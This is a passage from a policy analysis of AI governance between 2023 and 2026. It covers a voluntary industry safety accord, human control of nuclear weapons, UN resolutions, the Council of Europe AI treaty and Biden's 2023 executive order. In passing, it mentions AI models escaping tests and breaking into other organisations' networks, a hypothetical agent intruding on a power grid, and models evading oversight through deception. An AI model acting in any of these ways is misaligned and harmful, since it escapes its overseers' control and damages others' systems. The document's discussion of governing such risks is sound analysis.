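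Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, and the audits have no completion deadline. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which the signatories had not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by Semafor. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the consequences of missing a deadline are unclear.

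Supporters presented the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start" and not everything the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

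Critics mostly objected to relying on self-regulation at all. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing". Many Americans seem to share these doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

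### Whether the 2026 accord asks for more

The accord asks for more oversight within companies than the earlier pledges did. The White House commitments required outside experts to help test models, and the Seoul text required companies to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all". Neither required an independent auditor to examine a company's controls or a board committee to receive the results. The accord also addresses loss of control more directly. It calls for monitoring a model's alignment during training and preventing it from entering other systems. These measures cover a wider set of failures than testing whether a model can copy itself.

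The accord requires less when a company finds that a model is too dangerous. The four layers require companies to fix the problems they identify, but they set no threshold and do not commit companies to abandoning a model that cannot be fixed. They also direct the auditors' findings to the board, while the White House commitments and the G7 code called for public reports on safety tests. An auditor who found that a company's safeguards were failing could therefore satisfy the accord by telling only the board.

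The 2026 accord also has a narrower reach. Amazon and Microsoft, which had accepted both the White House and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it, and neither did any foreign company. The accord was an arrangement between the president and American companies, whereas the Biden administration had consulted 20 governments on its commitments and then took them to the G7.

For most of its signatories, the accord adds to earlier promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had promised at Seoul to set thresholds and hold back models that exceeded them. Under the accord, auditors check only whether a company's controls are working. If they also checked whether the company had respected its own thresholds, the Seoul promise would be much harder to break quietly.

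## Human control of nuclear weapons and talks with China

Because governments control nuclear weapons themselves, a president could stop AI from launching them without a company's consent or a new statute. The Biden administration had adopted a policy of human control by 2022, and it spent the next two years asking other countries to do the same. Negotiators removed a statement of that policy from the administration's own declaration on military AI in 2023, but President Xi Jinping accepted a shorter version in November 2024.

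### Where a human has to be

Military planners say a human is "in the loop" if a weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorised, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act without permission but a person can step in to stop it. The US Defense Department adopted this definition of "in the loop" in 2012, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

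AI could be used at any step in a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and officers and computers judge whether a signal is real. Advisers brief the president, who decides whether to fire, and crews then receive and carry out the order.

In an August 2022 paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the steps before the president decides, and "executing" covers those after. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 made this commitment national policy in nearly the same words.

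The word "informing" matters because a person can make a terrible decision based on bad information. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Real attacks are so rare that nearly all of even an excellent system's alarms will be false, so someone has to be willing to doubt them. If Soviet leaders had received a software assessment that an attack was certain, a human would still have decided whether to retaliate, but with much less chance of deciding well.

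### The clause that disappeared from the Political Declaration

The State Department released the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes the nuclear clause, one of about a dozen recommended practices. The clause repeated the 2022 promise in milder terms, saying that states "should" maintain human control. No other country publicly signed this version.

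About thirty countries joined the second version as soon as it was released that November, and more than fifty had joined by the following March. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) compares the two texts. States now promised "proactive" instead of "deliberate" steps against unintended bias. They agreed to make the design of military AI transparent to their own defence personnel as well as auditable by them. They also added a reference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

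The administration dropped the nuclear clause, the declaration's most specific protection against catastrophe, in return for more signatures. According to Depp, many of the new signatories had no nuclear weapons and did not want to seem to legitimise them by agreeing to rules for them. Their objection had some logic, since a rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon implies that someone is allowed to launch one.

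Some of the remaining measures could still apply to nuclear forces. Under these, states should have senior officials oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. However, Steene and Jenks note in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the paragraph on senior officials covers developing and deploying a system, but not using it.

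The declaration is worded more firmly than the safety passages agreed at Bletchley and Seoul. It lists practices that states "should" follow, but the endorsing states add that they "will" implement them and publish appropriate information about how. This still required little change from the United States. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks trace the paragraph on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles. They cite the senior reviews in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the oversight the declaration calls for. The text may have required more of countries with no such rules, but only a country's own defence personnel would audit its systems.

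The November text that Steene and Jenks reproduce still contains a pledge to keep discussing the practices, although Depp also reported that the states had dropped one. The states acted on the pledge. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries for the first meeting of endorsing states, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The 54 states that had endorsed the declaration by then planned to continue in three smaller groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Bahrain and Austria sharing the job of leading them.

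This work seems to have lapsed under President Trump. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* refers to training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that another group of countries take over that work. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a broader American shift from leading multilateral efforts on military AI to a more isolationist position.

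### One day in Geneva

Neither China nor Russia endorsed the declaration, so the administration had to approach them separately. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, two weeks after China joined the Bletchley Declaration, and agreed to start government talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and there was no second round before Biden left office.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from several technology and economic agencies.

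The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on advanced chips, and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

Participants later described the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans had come for a technical discussion and China had sent diplomats who specialised in the United States. The choice made sense for Beijing, because Washington was restricting China's access to chips while asking for its help with safety, and a diplomat responsible for the whole relationship was well placed to connect the two issues. He was less able to compare methods for testing a model. The talks gave each government a clearer idea of what the other wanted to discuss, which is useful at a first meeting but hard to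 count as a commitment about catastrophic risk.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The nuclear clause returned in September 2024, at the second summit on military AI, in Seoul. The summit's Blueprint for Action called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control, then repeated the long 2022 wording. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted the text. Evidently, either not everyone shared the objections that had removed the clause ten months earlier, or those objections could be overcome. China didn't sign, and the White House had earlier disclosed that China was refusing to commit to such limits.

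Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, which agree on nuclear weapons but differ on technology more generally. In the Chinese account, Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence" approach, American officials' phrase for tight restrictions on a few important technologies. In the White House account, Biden defended restrictions that protected national security. The argument from Geneva had therefore continued, but the two presidents still agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

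That sentence is narrower than the policy the United States already had. The table shows which parts of a nuclear launch each text places under human control. Some entries for the decision itself are implied by the wording.

| Text | Information and advice | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
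| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trump administration's report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

China accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons two months after declining a text that also covered the information behind that decision. The shorter wording may be why it agreed. Or Xi may have preferred to make the promise directly to the American president rather than join a text other countries had written, or Chinese officials may have needed more time.

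### Whether the promise changed anything

The statement required nothing new of the United States, whose armed forces had been under a broader version of the same policy for two years. The presidents set no date for another meeting on the subject and gave nobody the power to check whether either country complied.

Human control would have been difficult to verify even if they had wanted to check it. Inspectors under New START could count the warheads on a missile, but they could not have learned much about a command system by looking at the room that housed it. An officer at the console may approve whatever the software recommends. To find out whether the officer really has control, an inspector would need to know what the software does, how much time the officer has, and how often anyone overrules it. No nuclear power is likely to show a rival any of this, because it would reveal how to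 attack the system.

The usual reply, that China had not said this before, is a good one. American officials had been seeking a statement from Beijing, and they got it from Xi himself. Chinese officials who oppose giving machines more authority can now cite him.

Still, the promise required little of China in practice. Few national leaders would let a machine start a nuclear war, so neither government gives up much by ruling it out. This resembles the agreements that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought states would keep without enforcement. Governments are more tempted to use AI in the earlier steps. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to let software analyze its warning data, because software is faster, and a reason to worry if its rival does so first. Biden and Xi did not promise to restrain AI in those steps. Such a promise would require both governments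 to give up more, and would probably need some means of verification.

In March 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) found no governance framework devoted solely to AI and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, in a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply and enforce the principle of human control.

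All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have now made some statement in favour of human control of nuclear weapons, and so have India and Pakistan. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would "remain under human control". Russia wrote in its report for the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. These governments had their own reasons, and there is no evidence that they were following Biden and Xi. China's next statement, in a white paper of November 2025, was less specific. It called for humans to control "all relevant weapons systems", which sounds broader but lets the government decide which systems are relevant.

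The American policy continued under the next president, as one would expect of a commitment that matched what the armed forces already intended to do. In December 2024 Congress had written into the defence authorisation act that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

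### The votes at the United Nations

American votes at the UN complicate the picture. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), took note of the Biden–Xi affirmation and urged other governments to make similar ones.

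They also went well beyond it, demanding human control and oversight of the entire command system, including any AI in it. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they were doing so, as far as national security allowed. Outsiders could then have compared a government's later conduct with what it had disclosed, though this would not have amounted to verification.

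The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Although it cited the promise made by the United States and China, neither country voted for it. The United Nations record shows that the United States voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel, Britain, France, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

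Many states without nuclear weapons supported the Assembly's resolution, although similar states had resisted the clause in the Political Declaration. This may be because the Assembly demanded human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a country could vote for the rule without accepting that the weapons should exist. The United States might not have agreed to that phrase in its own declaration, but the support for it suggests that states had objected to legitimising the weapons, not to human control.

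The Trump administration's vote does not by itself show a break with Biden's policy, since Britain and France voted the same way. In a joint *Explanation of vote*, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025) complained that the resolution included too little about the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their 2022 promise on human control. Nuclear powers generally dislike other countries telling them how to run their forces, so a Biden or Harris administration might well have voted no or abstained. Nobody had put such a resolution to the Assembly before, so there is no earlier American vote to compare this one with.

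A better comparison is another resolution, on military AI in general, that the Assembly adopted the same day. The United States voted against it after voting for a similar text in 2024, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). This time it parted from its allies. Britain and France were among the sponsors, and the resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The resolution mainly required three days of informal discussions in Geneva.

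The United States also had a different objection, telling the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". This was a strong response to three days of informal talks. The United States likewise changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no, which Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. In February 2026 neither the United States nor China joined the declaration from the next summit on military AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States had endorsed the previous summit's Blueprint less than eighteen months earlier.

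The new administration therefore kept the policy on nuclear weapons but abandoned much of the diplomacy around it. Abandoning that diplomacy was only a modest setback for reducing catastrophic risk, because the general texts did not restrict anyone's nuclear forces, though they might have led to a more demanding agreement.

Countries without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure it, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference, according to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

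### The channel that reopened in 2026

Trump has described AI as a "race" for "global dominance" and has spoken against cooperating with China on AI safety. But in May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, his administration and the Chinese government agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents.

A reporting channel could help the two governments deal with an AI incident, which the 2024 statement did not do. Suppose that an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network, much as AI models had broken into other organisations' computers in incidents before the White House accord. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government. A prompt message from Washington could explain what had happened and help them stop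 the intrusion. American officials would want the same message if the agent were Chinese.

The channel works only if officials are willing to use it, however. A government that reports an incident admits that something has gone wrong, and may reveal what its companies' models can do. Each government also has to believe what the other reports. Older channels between the two countries have failed when relations were tense. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

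Put to the five questions, the 2024 and 2026 results look like this:

| Question | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does it name? | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | Incidents involving AI |
| Who must act? | Both governments | Both governments |
| What must they do? | Keep humans in control of the decision | Talk, and report incidents to each other |
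| Who can check? | Nobody | Each side learns what the other reports |
| Would the United States have done it anyway? | Yes, it already did | No, since a channel needs two governments |

The 2024 statement addresses a far worse harm and specifies it exactly. The 2026 agreement is vaguer about the danger but potentially deeper, because it calls for something neither government could do alone. It is too recent to judge by results, and a channel nobody uses would be worth less than a statement both governments honor. Even so, the more demanding agreement with China came under Trump, which complicates any simple account of 2025 as the end of American cooperation on AI safety.

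## United Nations resolutions and the Council of Europe treaty

At the United Nations, the Biden administration sought the consent of all 193 member states for resolutions on AI, whereas Biden's sentence with Xi on nuclear weapons needed only the two leaders' agreement. The administration also signed a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The resolutions have the widest support of anything in its AI diplomacy, and the treaty has the strongest legal form, but none of these texts names a catastrophic harm from AI.

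### The American resolution of March 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which American diplomats had drafted. The negotiations took nearly four months, according to *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024). *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (Data Center Knowledge, 2024) reports that the negotiations included more than 40 hours of sessions and that officials "did generally include most of" the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested.

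The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors, and China was not among them. By the day of adoption, 123 countries had joined the United States as co-sponsors, according to Lederer's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024). Interaksyon's *UN adopts first global artificial intelligence resolution* (2024) reports that China was one of them. Co-sponsoring a resolution signals more support than not objecting to it. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in an American law journal, says that the Assembly created no rules, began no work on a treaty and proposed no international body.

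The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" more than twenty times. It defines such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of rights and privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. The definition does not mention whether a model could help someone make a weapon or whether people could keep control of it. FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* reports a senior official as saying that the administration had tried to carry over the definitions of trustworthiness and reliability from Biden's executive order, but the resolution has no counterpart to the order's reporting rule for developers.

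The Assembly came closest to catastrophic risk in the preamble, which lists the possible effects of improper or malicious use of AI. These include slower progress on development goals, wider digital divides, discrimination, unreliable information, violations of privacy and, last, a higher risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". That phrase is presumably broad enough to cover both a biological attack and a wave of online fraud. The words "catastrophic", "weapon" and "frontier" do not appear in the resolution.

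The main operative verbs show where the Assembly was firmest:

| Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "Resolves" | Closing digital divides, and promoting AI that speeds up development |
| "Calls upon" | Helping developing countries, and giving up AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| "Encourages" | Regulation, testing, security, labelling and most other safeguards |

The UN General Assembly encouraged governments, "where appropriate", to promote safe AI in seventeen ways. One is "encouraging effective measures", including testing, to find and reduce risks before deployment. A government could comply by encouraging others to take these measures. Another is promoting human oversight, for which the examples are the review of automated decisions and redress for people those decisions harm. These would help someone whom software had wrongly refused a benefit, but they have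 little to do with a model that escapes its developer's control.

In a stricter paragraph on human rights, the Assembly called on all member states to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their rights. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul never asked one another to stop using a dangerous model. A broad reading of the paragraph could cover catastrophic risk, since a mass-casualty attack violates the right to life, but the Assembly emphasized people "in vulnerable situations".

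The resolution covers only the "non-military domain", a limit that the official quoted by FedScoop called "a purposeful choice" in seeking consensus. The limit kept autonomous weapons and governments' own weapons programmes out of the negotiation, along with some of the hardest arguments. But a commercial chatbot is civilian technology, so the limit does not explain why the Assembly left out the risk of terrorists using one to make a biological weapon. Ministers in Seoul described almost exactly this danger two months later.

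American officials described AI's risks in stronger language than they had put into the resolution. On the day it was adopted, Harris (2024) repeated her view that governments must address everything from "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to bias, in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*. The American ambassador told the Assembly that AI posed many existential challenges, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The danger she then described was AI-generated content that could undermine elections.

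In July 2024, China led a second resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. It was also non-binding and limited to non-military AI. The resolution called for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment, as Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post. The American resolution uses nearly the same words, quite possibly because Chinese diplomats had asked for them. The wording suited China, which objected to American restrictions on chips, but neither resolution required the United States to lift any.

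### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, described the compact as a "near-term technology policy agenda" that covered data flows, information integrity and digital public infrastructure as well as AI.

The final version of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is limited to non-military matters, a restriction missing from an earlier draft. In both versions, governments recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", but did not specify them. Leaders did write of "catastrophic and existential risks" at the start of the Pact for the Future, but they were describing the state of the world in general.

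The compact's promises on AI were at least easy to check. Governments said they would "establish" an international scientific panel on AI and "initiate" a global dialogue on governing it. In August 2025 the Assembly settled the terms for both, including a panel of 40 members, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Governments followed through on these promises better than the Seoul ministers did on their thresholds, although the panel can only assess evidence and the dialogue is only a forum for discussion.

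The Biden administration had not wanted new UN bodies for AI. In April 2024 it sent other governments a confidential paper, described in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024). The paper was a response to proposals from an advisory group of about 38 experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres. The group proposed a $10 billion fund, a small AI office in the UN secretariat, and a scientific panel that would report every six months on advances in AI and give governments early warning of its risks. American officials replied that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They thought a scientific panel could be counterproductive because its members might struggle to agree on technical questions.

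By September the United States had accepted the panel. In the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), Ambassador Chris Lu said that his government was "proud to have supported" the compact, but that the Pact and its annexes created no rights or obligations under international law. He also cautioned against duplication on AI, and said that the compact did not require a UN office for AI and that the United States did not support one.

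The worry about duplication was reasonable, because Yoshua Bengio's panel was preparing its interim report on much the same risks when American officials wrote their paper. But early warning was the part of the UN proposals most relevant to catastrophic risk, and it would have reached many countries that attended neither Bletchley nor Seoul.

The paper also listed work that existing UN agencies could do, such as using AI to improve food security and weather forecasts. American officials apparently wanted the UN to concentrate on AI's uses while smaller groups of countries dealt with its dangers. China's ambassador, still arguing for a leading UN role, warned in the same Assembly debate against letting "a small circle" monopolise the subject. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later rejected "centralized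 control and global governance" of AI. Biden's officials had already resisted new UN bodies.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor countries' use of AI and verify that it was peaceful. This would have been a much deeper commitment, but it was never negotiated, and even his advisers thought it premature.

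### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States was one of the first ten signatories, along with Britain, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024).

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) uses "shall" where the summit declarations use "plan" or "encourage". Under Article 16, each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider how severe and how likely the harm is, include monitoring and record-keeping, and require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether it needs to ban or suspend any use it considers incompatible with those values.

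Suppose a welfare ministry wants software to detect fraudulent claims. The ministry would first estimate how often the software might accuse honest people, and whether some groups would suffer more than others. It would test the software before using it, where appropriate, and again after any major change, and keep records of what it found. If officials could not make the software fair enough, the government would have to consider banning that use.

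A government could apply the same method to a frontier model by estimating the severity and likelihood of an AI-assisted pandemic and arguing that the right to life obliges it to act. But the treaty does not require any government to look for such a danger, and several limits on its scope keep it from applying where the danger is most likely to arise.

The treaty is much weaker on companies than on governments, though companies build nearly all frontier models. As SecurityWeek pointed out, Article 3 says a party "shall apply" the treaty to its public authorities, and to companies acting for them, but requires it only to "address" the risks from other private actors. A party can do so by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch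 Treaty Database. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. An American government that ratified the treaty might have argued that the companies' voluntary pledges qualified as "other appropriate measures".

National security is also exempt. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes a "blanket exemption" that applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it can cover contractors as well as armies. Governments must still respect international law in this work, but they need not follow the treaty. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. These exemptions make sense for governments that want to keep military secrets, but they also exempt much of the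 official work on AI-aided weapons and hacking, because it is national security work.

The treaty also generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore apply if a model broke into other organisations' computers during a test. It would probably not apply to a developer training a dangerous model in private, although safeguards against loss of control would first matter at that stage.

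The United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it, so it accepted none of these duties in full. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a country that has signed a treaty from defeating its object and purpose until the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, though American officials have long treated many of its rules as customary law. The duty requires very little in this case, since failing to test a system would hardly defeat the purpose of a human rights treaty. A president can also end the duty with a letter, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

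The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. A 2026 Council of Europe leaflet still listed every G7 country as a signatory, so the American signature evidently remained in place well into Trump's second term.

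### Legal force, breadth and attention to catastrophic risk

The table sets these texts beside the summit declarations.

| Text | Who joined | Legally binding? | Most serious AI harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No | "Catastrophic" harm, from misuse or loss of control |
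| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | No | None |
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | UN members, by consensus | No | "Compound threats from malicious actors" |
| Global Digital Compact | UN members, by consensus | No | Unspecified "new risks for humanity" |
| Framework Convention | 21 signatories, one ratification by June 2026 | Yes, on its parties, once in force | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

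The texts with the widest membership and the only treaty paid less attention to catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministers' statement. But the Seoul Declaration had the fewest members and named no grave harm, so a small membership was not enough to produce precise language. The evidence that legally binding texts paid less attention to catastrophic risk comes from a single treaty.

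Each forum's purpose helps explain what it addressed. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises that readers need to understand the treaty in the context of the organisation that negotiated it. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so its treaty is about those subjects. Most UN members are developing countries, and the General Assembly's resolutions were mainly about development. Britain called the Bletchley summit specifically to discuss frontier AI.

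A broad or legally binding international text can still address catastrophic weapons. Security Council Resolution 1540, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, binds every country, and the General Assembly directly addressed AI in nuclear command in December 2025. But the 2025 resolution's sponsors accepted a divided vote, while the countries negotiating the 2024 texts wanted consensus, which gives every country a chance to block a sentence it dislikes.

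Most published criticism of the UN texts is that they did too little about near-term concerns. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports complaints that the Global Digital Compact paid too little attention to human rights and became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus. Critics of the administration's priorities could also argue that near-term concerns crowded out catastrophic risks.

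The argument that other subjects crowded out catastrophic risk rests on what the United States could have asked for. American diplomats wrote the first draft of the March 2024 resolution and spent months discussing thousands of edits with every major power. China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and Harris used it on the day the Assembly adopted the resolution. The drafters could have added a sentence about biological weapons without removing anything on schools or farming. They left it out, so the Assembly's definition of safe AI does not cover the most dangerous things a model might do.

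The administration's defenders can argue that most countries had priorities other than catastrophic risk. Data Center Knowledge reported that the administration went to the UN after critics complained that earlier AI agreements had left out developing nations. Few of those nations had a frontier developer to regulate or an institute that could test a model. Their more immediate concerns were whether AI could detect diseases or predict floods, and whether they could afford it. By offering them help, the United States won the support of more than 120 countries for a text that also protected human rights. The US ambassador suggested that the negotiations could be a model for talks on military AI, according to UN DESA's *General assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

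This defence explains convincingly why development and rights came first. It explains less convincingly why catastrophic risk was not mentioned at all, although the administration may have judged that even one sentence would lose it the consensus. The United States still pursued the subject elsewhere. Its officials joined the Seoul ministers' statement two months later and were testing models by the autumn. A sentence acknowledging the risk would also have changed little by itself. The resistance to a UN panel with an early-warning role potentially did more harm, because most countries had no other official source of advice on what frontier models could do.

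## The US rules that stood behind the diplomacy

The texts that the United States joined abroad created no duties for AI companies. At home, an executive order of October 2023 and an export rule of January 2025 placed legal duties on companies, and a national security memorandum of October 2024 gave instructions to federal agencies. All three dealt with catastrophic risk in some form. President Trump's administration undid the executive order and the export rule within four months of taking office.

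### The reporting duty of October 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 released its code of conduct and two days before the Bletchley Declaration. Much of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerns workers, civil rights, consumer protection and government hiring. Its treatment of the most capable models is more exact than anything the United States agreed abroad that week. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

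- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The American definition was much more precise than what the governments at Bletchley said. The following May, the ministers at Seoul described weapons and the evasion of oversight about as precisely as the definition had. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was wise, given how easily British and American testers later got past them.

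Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intention to. A company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report its safety test results. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, these were to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication, much the same subjects as in the July 2023 pledges. A company that had run no test on biological weapons would have had no results to report. Still, officials would have learned how companies guarded their weights, a subject on which most signatories of the White House pledges gave the public no usable evidence.

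The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help presidents secure industrial supplies for national defence. Biden justified the reports as a way to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This stretches a law about supplies, but a government that depends on AI for defence has good reason to ask whether it works safely and whether spies can steal it. Biden used the Act only to collect information, and did not require a licence for dangerous models or give anyone the power to stop a release.

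In the order, Biden also used emergency economic powers to seek information about AI training by foreigners without asking their governments. He told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computers to train a very large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations covered

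Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. Because the duty began with training, Biden tied it to the amount of computation used, which companies could calculate in advance. Until the Commerce Department defined a better trigger, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

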